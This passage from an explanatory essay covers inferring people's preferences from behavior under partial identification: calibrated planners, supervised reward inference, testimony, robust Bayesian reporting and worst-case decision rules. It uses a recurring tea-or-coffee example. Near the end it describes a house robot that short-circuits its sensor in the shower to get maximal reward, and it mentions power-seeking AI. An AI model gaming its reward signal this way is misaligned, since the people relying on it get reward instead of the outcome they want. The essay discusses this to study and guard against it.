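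Ann and Bob can test the assumption by making the errands more and more like the person's own choices, for example by asking for a drink for a close colleague on a quiet afternoon. If the success rate changes between kinds of errand, it may well change again when the person chooses for themselves. Ann and Bob can't check the success rate for those choices, because they don't know what the person wants. They could also be wrong about what the person wants on an errand, since someone who resents the manager might bring the wrong drink on purpose.

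Shah and colleagues tried calibration on simulated agents that moved around small mazes with rewards in a few squares. The twelve kinds of agent included short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning in 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They scored the inferred rewards by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following them.

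| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

All the methods in the table used the same kind of network, which only approximates planning. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score for optimal agents from 86.9% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias, which seems too pessimistic about their own results. The exact planner averaged only 71.9% across all twelve kinds of agent, because it did very badly on some of the noisy ones.

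The last row of the table shows that, without known rewards or an optimal starting point, the method recovered almost nothing of what the agents wanted but predicted their actions best. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that learned the least about values. When the researchers moved the walls of the mazes, this method predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 62.0% for the method that learned from known rewards.

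In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer the reward in any given state directly from recordings of behavior. Their main experiments used simulated robot arms and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 states labeled with their true reward. In one test, the arm only reached toward the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822 for getting the object to its goal, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that copy the demonstrator or assume it is nearly optimal scored zero or less.

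The approach also worked on a simpler task in which the arm reached for the mirror image of the goal. The network had learned from its training examples what such behavior meant. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, the approach did at least as well as their calibrated planner for all twelve kinds of agent.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behavior, each weighted by how often it produced that behavior in the training tasks. Suppose the training data contained many people who pick tea 80% of the time, and 95% of them preferred tea. The method would then in effect give the next such person a 0.95 chance of preferring tea. Ann gives the same probability, but the method gets it from a measured frequency instead of a prior.

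This frequency is only right if the behavior in use comes from the same distribution as in training. The method also needs a lot of labeled data. When the arm circled around a wrong position, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labeled states each reduced the score for picking up and placing objects from 0.78 to 0.02. Where the labels missed part of the state space, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that a policy could exploit. Researchers know every reward in a simulator because they wrote it, but to apply the method to people, somebody first has to find enough tasks whose purpose is beyond dispute.

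### Ask about whatever varies

People aren't equally careful about everything they value. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay no attention to how close the cup comes to a laptop. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't mind the cup passing near the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes this with a version of Boltzmann choice that has a separate β for each feature of the task. The probability of a movement is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ measures feature i, θᵢ is its value to the person and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behavior. A person who values distance from the laptop at 2 but pays it no attention behaves just like one who attends to it fully and values it at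 0.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people usually keep what they attend to within a narrow range. It then names the feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. If the question raises β for that feature from 0 to 5, the product becomes 10 for the person who values the distance and stays at 0 for the one who doesn't.

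The robot has to assume that the question makes people attend to the laptop. If someone hears it and still doesn't attend to the laptop, the robot will conclude that they don't mind. The question also doesn't rule out the sign flip, which Merker and colleagues exclude by not allowing a negative β.

In a study with a real robot arm, twelve people gave new demonstrations after the robot named a feature, after it showed what it had learned so far, or without any guidance. The learned reward's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named a feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned and by 0.018 without guidance.

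These numbers depend on how the researchers weighted the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, they gave that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and the other features a low one. With equal weights, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers used the unequal weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. So most of the improvement came from the assumption about attention.

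That assumption has some independent support. After the robot named a feature, most participants said they had emphasized it, and their movements varied more in the other features. But the researchers had told everyone beforehand to keep the cup away from laptops and people, so the study tested whether a question directs attention and included no one who was indifferent to the features. An indifferent person should still vary as much as before when asked about a feature, and might also say that they don't mind.

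### Use what people say

The most obvious remedy is to ask the tea drinker which drink they prefer. If Bob thinks there is a 95% chance that people name their real favorite, whatever they do at the machine, the answer "tea" multiplies his odds of a tea preference by 19. Unlimited cups alone leave his probability of that preference at 0.39, and the answer raises it to 0.92. Asking again adds little, because someone who gave a false answer out of politeness will probably repeat it.

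The answer helps because a fault at the machine, such as swapped labels, is unlikely to affect what the person says. A coffee lover who both presses the wrong button and misreports their preference still fits all the data, but that explanation requires two faults. Bob's 0.95 is itself a prior about how reports relate to values. If it is wrong, the person's answers may conflict with their other choices, such as which drink they pay for when the machine is broken.

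Armstrong considers much larger amounts of testimony in *Learning human preferences* (2020). An algorithm could read psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which are full of information about what people want and where they go wrong, but writing is also behavior. One of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior and everything people have written is that the person is always rational and the texts are just things people do, with no more authority than a dishonest politician's speech. This remains one of the simplest explanations when the data also includes everyone else's behavior.

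In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples are enough, such as "people are at least weakly rational" or one clear case of anchoring marked as a bias. They show the algorithm roughly what a preference is, so it can start to treat the literature as information and learn the rest from it. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this. Anchoring looks formally much like a taste, and the moral preference for purity seems to reuse the machinery of disgust. The algorithm would then sort the labeled examples correctly but go wrong on unlabeled cases. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the algorithm would still lack the distinction it needs to interpret the texts.

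One part of Merker and colleagues' study resembles the optimistic scenario. Before looking for gaps in the demonstrations, they asked a language model which of eight features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and the model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork. This common sense, drawn from human writing, is useful, but judging which features are relevant is much easier than judging whether a particular choice was a mistake.

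In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A person's preferences should affect both, while many biases affect the two differently. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in what they say they want. The differences would show where to look for biases, though someone would still have to say which side is biased. Martin expected the comparison to reduce the number of assumptions needed, but not to zero.

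### Look inside the agent

Two agents can behave identically and work differently inside. Access to the agent's code can therefore separate explanations that its behavior never could.

A normative assumption can also pick out a reward function with a short rule. Suppose a program scans an agent's code for one component that assigns a number to each history of events, and another that takes this component and a history and returns an action. If the program can verify that the agent always acts by running the second component on the first, it reports the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it reports a reward of zero everywhere. No program can make this check for all possible code, but it is feasible for many agents. The rule might fit on a page even if the reward function it finds is vastly longer. A normative assumption can therefore be far simpler than the values it extracts,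 even if Conjecture 9 is true and sensible values are hard to work out from the policy.

This rule would presumably find nothing in a human brain and return zero. A rule for people would have to include assumptions about how human minds work, which would make it longer. But it would only have to work for people, so it could still be much shorter than a description of a person's values.

Even for software, the rule needs one more condition. Many engineers write a cost function and a planner that minimizes it. The scan would find both components and report the cost as the reward, which is the sign flip. But an observer with access to the code can change the numbers and run the agent again, which nobody can do with a person. If raising the number for tea makes the agent avoid tea, the planner minimizes. The observer can also check this way whether a component controls the agent's behavior.

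Most current AI systems are neural networks, which don't have such neatly separated components. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because very different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They add that a goal can also depend on the outside world. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

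The experiment is only weak evidence that nobody can read goals from a network. The weights determine everything the network does, so someone who ran it on examples from both tasks could probably tell which one it had learned. The weights most likely contained this information in a form the probes couldn't use, and Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the type of probe may explain the failure. Learning to sort points into two groups is also very different from wanting something. The experiment does show that access to the weights isn't enough without a good idea of what to look for.

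### Knowledge or stipulation?

We can see these remedies as a new kind of evidence because, unlike the cups, the errands could have favored either explanation. If the person had brought the right drink only twice in ten attempts, Ann and Bob would have had odds of 4,096 to 1 in favor of "contrary". Armstrong rejects both the idea that the impossibility result is irrelevant in practice and the idea that it means we can't really know anything about people's preferences.

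Others will object that the remedies only replace one prior assumption with another. Ann and Bob no longer have to assume that the person is reliable, but they now have to assume that reliability on errands carries over to the person's own choices. Merker and colleagues have to assume that people attend to what the robot asks about, and anyone who relies on testimony has to assume that people mean what they say. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness measures capture how well a system fits a particular framework, rather than an objective property of the system. In their view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well, though they accept such measures as practical tools when researchers state the assumptions.

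Some remedies rely more on stipulation than others, and a good way to tell how much is to ask what result would have changed the observer's mind. No behavior could count against the assumption that β is positive, so it is entirely a stipulation, though a very plausible one. The errands are mostly evidence, but using them also requires an assumption. Ann and Bob can test that assumption on similar errands and other people, but never on the choices they care about.

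Moving the prior to a new assumption is still worthwhile if people disagree less about that assumption. If Ann and Bob both have 10% doubt about the errands, the gap between them shrinks from 0.56 to 0.08. If Bob's doubt were 50%, he would reach only 0.63, and most of the disagreement would remain. But they would now disagree about whether people choose as carefully for themselves as for a visitor, which they can at least begin to investigate.

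## Report and act on what the data leave open

Even when nobody can run the errands, or their results still leave some doubt, somebody may have to publish a finding about the person's preference or bring them a drink.

### What a single number hides

Suppose Ann reports, after a thousand cups, a probability of 0.95 that the person prefers tea. That number combines what the cups established with her prior belief about reliability, but readers will probably assume that it comes mostly from the cups and that more cups would improve it.

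Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose reporting these two ingredients separately. In their terms, the belief about the preference given the policy is the "unrevisable" part of the prior. The 2020 working paper of the same title shows how much this part can matter in estimating how a rise in interest rates affects economic output. Economists often choose a supposedly neutral prior for the unrevisable part, which here gave credible intervals 20–40% shorter than intervals that hold for every choice of that part. In one model, the neutral prior implied that output falls for a while, although other priors that fit the data equally well gave this a very low probability.

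The working paper measures the prior's contribution as 1 minus the ratio of the ordinary credible interval's width to the width of the interval that holds for every unrevisable prior. In the survey of ages in completed years, unlimited data and a flat prior give a 90% interval 0.9 years wide. An interval that holds for every prior must cover the full year from 40 to 41, so the measure is 0.1. An analyst whose prior puts the central 90% between 40.4 and 40.6 would get 0.8, which means that most of the apparent precision comes from the prior.

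### Report which answers remain possible

One alternative is to report only the identified set. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, put a prior on what the data can identify but not on where the truth lies within the set. One of their main examples is inferring people's utility functions from behavior.

Take the large company in which everyone drinks tea or coffee and gets their favorite at least 75% of the time. The method then has four steps:

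1. Put a prior on the share t of employees who take tea, and update it on a sample.
2. Draw many values of t from the posterior.
3. For each value, work out which shares of employees could *prefer* tea. They run from (t − 0.25)/0.75 to t/0.75.
4. Count how often the resulting range has the property of interest.

The table assumes a flat prior on t and a sample in which 60% take tea.

| Question | 100 employees | 10,000 employees |
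|---|---|---|
| Could exactly half prefer tea? | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Must more than half prefer tea? | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Could more than half prefer tea? | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kline and Tamer prove that, apart from borderline cases, the probability of a true statement about the identified set goes to 1 as data accumulate and the probability of a false one goes to 0. The prior washes out because the set is identifiable even though the share of tea lovers isn't. But these probabilities are about the set, and most people would want to know about the share itself. The 0.00 in the second row means that the data don't establish a majority for tea, though there may well be one.

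*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) extends the method to choices that vary smoothly with circumstances, such as the temperature outside. Kline and Tamer's version allows only finitely many unknown probabilities, so an analyst would have to sort the days into a few temperature bands. Tamer and Walker put a flexible prior on the whole curve that relates temperature to the probability of tea, draw curves from the posterior, and compute the set of compatible preferences for each curve. They give conditions under which these sets concentrate on the true set.

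Sometimes no preference fits a draw. Tamer and Walker use the share of such draws to test the model's assumptions. Suppose we assume the tea drinker is at least 90% reliable, and they take tea 80 times out of 100. With a flat prior on the long-run share, the probability that neither preference fits is 0.999, so we should give up the assumption. The weaker assumption that people are right more often than wrong cannot fail this test, because one of the two preferences fits almost any share of tea.

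### Report a range of probabilities

Readers may still want a probability for the preference itself. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for the policy but allow every possible belief about the rest, and report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities. The lowest probability of a claim is the probability that it holds throughout the identified set, because if the set contains even one exception, some prior puts all its weight there. The highest is the probability that the claim holds somewhere in the set. With a sample of 100, the probability that most employees prefer tea ranges from 0.29 to 1, as the last two rows of the table above show. Both methods produce these numbers, but here they are bounds on the probability of a claim about the preference instead of probabilities about the identified set.

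For the tea drinker, the range depends on what we assume about reliability. The next table again uses a flat prior on the long-run share of tea.

| Assumed reliability | 8 teas in 10 cups | 80 teas in 100 cups | Unlimited cups, 80% tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| At least 0.3 | 0.69 to 0.999 | 0.99 to 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

Without a lower limit on reliability, a tea lover and a coffee lover can each fit any share of tea, so the justified range for a tea preference is 0 to 1 after any number of cups. A lower limit of 0.3 rules out a coffee lover here, because a coffee lover would need a reliability of 0.2. If the person had taken tea 65% of the time, a coffee lover would need a reliability of 0.35, which the limit allows, and the range in the second row would also have ended at 0 to 1.

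When the range is disappointingly wide, such as 0 to 1, Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest looking for further credible assumptions or narrowing the set of priors. They don't count the width as a defect of the method. The full range includes the belief of someone who is certain that people always press the wrong button, which few readers will need to allow for. Suppose everyone in the office starts with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 that the person prefers tea, and between 0.6 and 0.95 that the person is reliable, and treats the two as independent. If the only possible reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, as for Ann and Bob, then after unlimited cups the office's probabilities that the person prefers tea will range from 0.39 to 0.95, with Bob at one end and Ann at the other.

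Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether people should hold one prior or many, and they recommend reporting both the result from a single prior and the range of results across many. This seems right, because Ann's 0.95 is useful to anyone who shares her view of how reliable people are, and everyone else can see from the range how much the answer depends on that view.

### Serve tea, coffee or nothing

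Now suppose Ann and Bob each have to decide what to serve the person. Serving the preferred drink is worth +1, serving the other drink −1, and serving nothing 0. After watching unlimited cups, Ann expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from serving tea, so she serves it. Bob expects 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 from serving coffee, so he serves it. More watching won't change either decision, so one of them will keep serving the wrong drink.

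The payoffs also determine how much other evidence would be worth. Certainty about the preference would raise the expected value to 1, a gain of 0.10 per cup for Ann and 0.78 for Bob. If they could ask the person and get a true answer with probability 0.95, whatever the person does at the machine, Bob would follow the answer and expect 0.90 instead of 0.22. Ann would gain nothing from asking once, because "tea" would confirm her choice and "coffee" would leave her at even odds, with no reason to switch.

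### Maximize the expected reward

Ann and Bob both chose the action with the highest expected reward, as is usual in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir developed the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly so that a machine could learn a policy from an expert. If the machine knows how its actions affect the world, maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

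This average behaves oddly when it includes a reward function R and its reverse −R. If these are the only two candidates and R has probability p, the average is

pR + (1 − p)(−R) = (2p − 1)R

Ann's average is 0.90R, where R is the tea lover's reward function. Bob's is −0.22R, which is a weak preference for coffee. At p = 0.5, R and −R cancel, and every action looks equally good. With the simplicity priors from earlier, the average is 0.78R in language A, where the sensible pair is three bits shorter than its sign flip, and −0.78R in language B. An assistant that used language B would work against the person, even though it predicted their behavior perfectly.

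Complete cancellation stops the assistant from favoring either side, but that doesn't make it safe. An average of zero leaves all actions tied, including doing nothing, and any third reward function breaks the tie. Even if that function has a posterior probability of one in a million, the assistant will take the action that maximizes it, because multiplying a reward function by a small positive number doesn't change which action is best.

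Some methods also take account of bad outcomes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) approximates the posterior in larger problems than earlier Bayesian methods could handle, including two Atari games learned from raw pixels. It then uses the posterior to choose policies by expected reward or by a risk-averse criterion, such as the average over the worst few percent of cases. If Ann considered only the worst 20% of cases, she would expect 0.5 from serving tea and would still serve it. Bob would expect −1 from either drink and serve nothing. This criterion makes both of them more careful, but their priors still determine the size of the bad tail. The method also assumes Boltzmann choice with a positive β, so its posterior contains no sign flips.

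### Prepare for the worst case

The other approach avoids probabilities for whatever the data can't settle. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the complaint that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function among those that fit and then plan as if it were the true one. (Treating an estimate as the truth can be expensive even when the uncertainty comes only from limited data. In simulated interest-rate decisions, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, found that it led to almost eight times the median expected regret of a Bayesian rule in one setting and three times in another.)

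Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose loss is smallest under the least favorable reward function that fits the observed behavior. For planning, the loss is the regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. Serving tea has a regret of 0 if the person prefers tea and 2 if they prefer coffee, and these values are reversed for serving coffee. Serving nothing has a regret of 1 in both cases, so it is the choice under the worst-case rule. Tossing a coin between tea and coffee is equally good under this rule, because its expected regret is also 1 in both cases.

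Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, computes it when the task is to estimate how strongly somebody prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest answers among the reward functions compatible with the data, reports their midpoint, and gives half the distance between them as the worst possible error. They prove that it can come as close as desired to the best worst-case result with a manageable amount of data and computation. The proof requires at least one reward function to satisfy all the constraints with some room to spare.

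In a demonstration of Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to balls, squares and triangles along a road. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, narrow the answer to between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL reports 0.2 with a possible error of 0.82, while an arbitrary reward function compatible with the feedback could be wrong by about 1.64. The true answer is 0.39, so the estimate is off by only 0.19. But the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers, and a user who saw only the 0.2 would not know that.

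The worst-case rule often recommends randomizing. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the rule picks one of two options with certainty if that option is better throughout the range of possible effects, and randomizes if the range includes zero. In the office with the blocked corridor, setting out for the kitchen is worth 1 less than staying under the tea reward and 1.7 more under the walk reward. An assistant following this rule on the person's behalf would set out with probability 1.7/2.7, or 63%, which limits the expected regret to 0.63 under both rewards. With noisy data and a wide enough range, the rule may ignore the data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Jörg Stoye's result that a planner should follow the sign of an estimate when little ambiguity remains and toss a fair coin when a lot does.

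### What each rule costs

If Ann's beliefs are right, serving nothing gives up 0.90 per cup to guard against something that happens one time in twenty. The worst-case rule takes no account of how improbable the worst case is, so adding a single far-fetched reward function can change which action it selects, and the set of candidates has to be chosen carefully. Maximizing the expected reward gives such a candidate little weight, but it exposes the person to mistakes in the prior. If the person prefers coffee, Ann's rule yields 2 less per cup than the best choice.

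One compromise is to use the data to learn about the identifiable part and apply the worst case only to the rest, as Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) do in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. Another is to limit the worst case to beliefs that somebody holds. For example, if Ann and Bob have to agree on one action and don't want to toss a coin, they can consider the worst case under only their two sets of beliefs.

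| Action | Ann expects | Bob expects | Lower of the two | Larger regret of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.43 |
| Coffee | −0.90 | 0.22 | −0.90 | 1.80 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

They serve nothing if they want the best guaranteed expected reward, but tea if they want to minimize the larger regret, because Ann has much more to lose from a compromise than Bob. Kitagawa and Martinalli likewise distinguish a worst-case rule based on expected loss from one based on regret. An instruction to be cautious therefore needs to specify which rule to use.

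### The half-maximal regret bound

Serving nothing had a worst-case regret of 1, half the maximum possible. No rule can guarantee a regret below half the maximum, according to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann adapt to the inference of values. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues first proved the theorem for agents whose reward signal may be wrong, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

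Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reward signal. The robot may be following a false reward whether it stays in the shower or bakes cakes instead.

The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn in t steps. The agent's policy earns G, so its regret is M − G. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, but the sensor's errors also change, so that the agent sees exactly the same signals. It therefore behaves in the same way and earns t − G, while the best policy there earns t − m. Its regret is

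(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. We get the bound by choosing the world in which M − m is largest.

For values, the two worlds correspond to R and −R, and the signals correspond to the person's behavior. That behavior fits both R and −R if the planner is unrestricted.

Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because they allow every possible reward function and every possible corruption, which leaves no connection between what the agent sees and what is good. But their proof uses only one reward function and its reverse, so excluding thousands of strange candidates doesn't help as long as those two remain. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar bound and illustrates it with two candidates that aren't exact opposites. One rewards the agent only for being in a first state, and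 the other only for being in a second. An agent does best in the worst case by alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either candidate.

The bound also doesn't measure how likely the bad case is. Ann can accept the theorem and still serve tea, because she assigns only a 5% probability to the coffee lover. The bound no longer applies once an assumption or new evidence rules out the reversed reward function, for example if we know that people are right more often than wrong.

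Partial assumptions may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also considered agents that know that some states are free of corruption and know a limit on how many others are corrupt. Bayesian agents that tried to correct for the corruption could still come close to the maximum regret. An agent can be more robust if it picks at random among the options that look good rather than always taking the best-looking one, provided that truly good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

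### When the ambiguity is harmless

We can leave the question open when every remaining reward function recommends the same action, as the tea reward and the walk reward do while the corridor is open. Lazzati and Metelli's measure of the data's uninformativeness for the task is then zero. The measure also helps in the many cases where the recommendations differ but the difference matters little. Skalse and Abate had earlier asked only whether all the candidate reward functions were equivalent for a given purpose.

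It can also help to look for another action. Suppose Ann and Bob could bring a tray with both drinks. If the person can see what is in the cups and takes the one they like, the tray is worth 1 under either preference, and the disagreement no longer matters. If wasting a drink lowers the value by 0.2, the tray is still worth 0.8 for certain. Bob would bring it, and so would anyone who follows the worst-case rule. Ann would go back to serving tea because she expects 0.90 from it.

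The tray works because the tea lover and the coffee lover both like having the choice. Someone with exactly the reverse of the tea lover's values would value the tray at −1. More generally, an action can be best under both R and −R only if all the available actions are equally good, since the best action under −R is the worst under R. So anyone who relies on an action that is best under every candidate has already ruled out the complete reversal of the person's values.

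The scale of the rewards can matter when we hedge between reward functions, even though it is harmless for each one separately, because both decision rules compare a tea lover's loss with a coffee lover's. If the coffee lover's rewards were 20 times as large, Ann would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 from serving tea and 0.05 from serving coffee, so she would switch to coffee while still 95% sure that the person prefers tea. In this example, Ann can learn from the cups only how often the person picks each drink, so she has to decide on other grounds how much is at stake for each kind of person.
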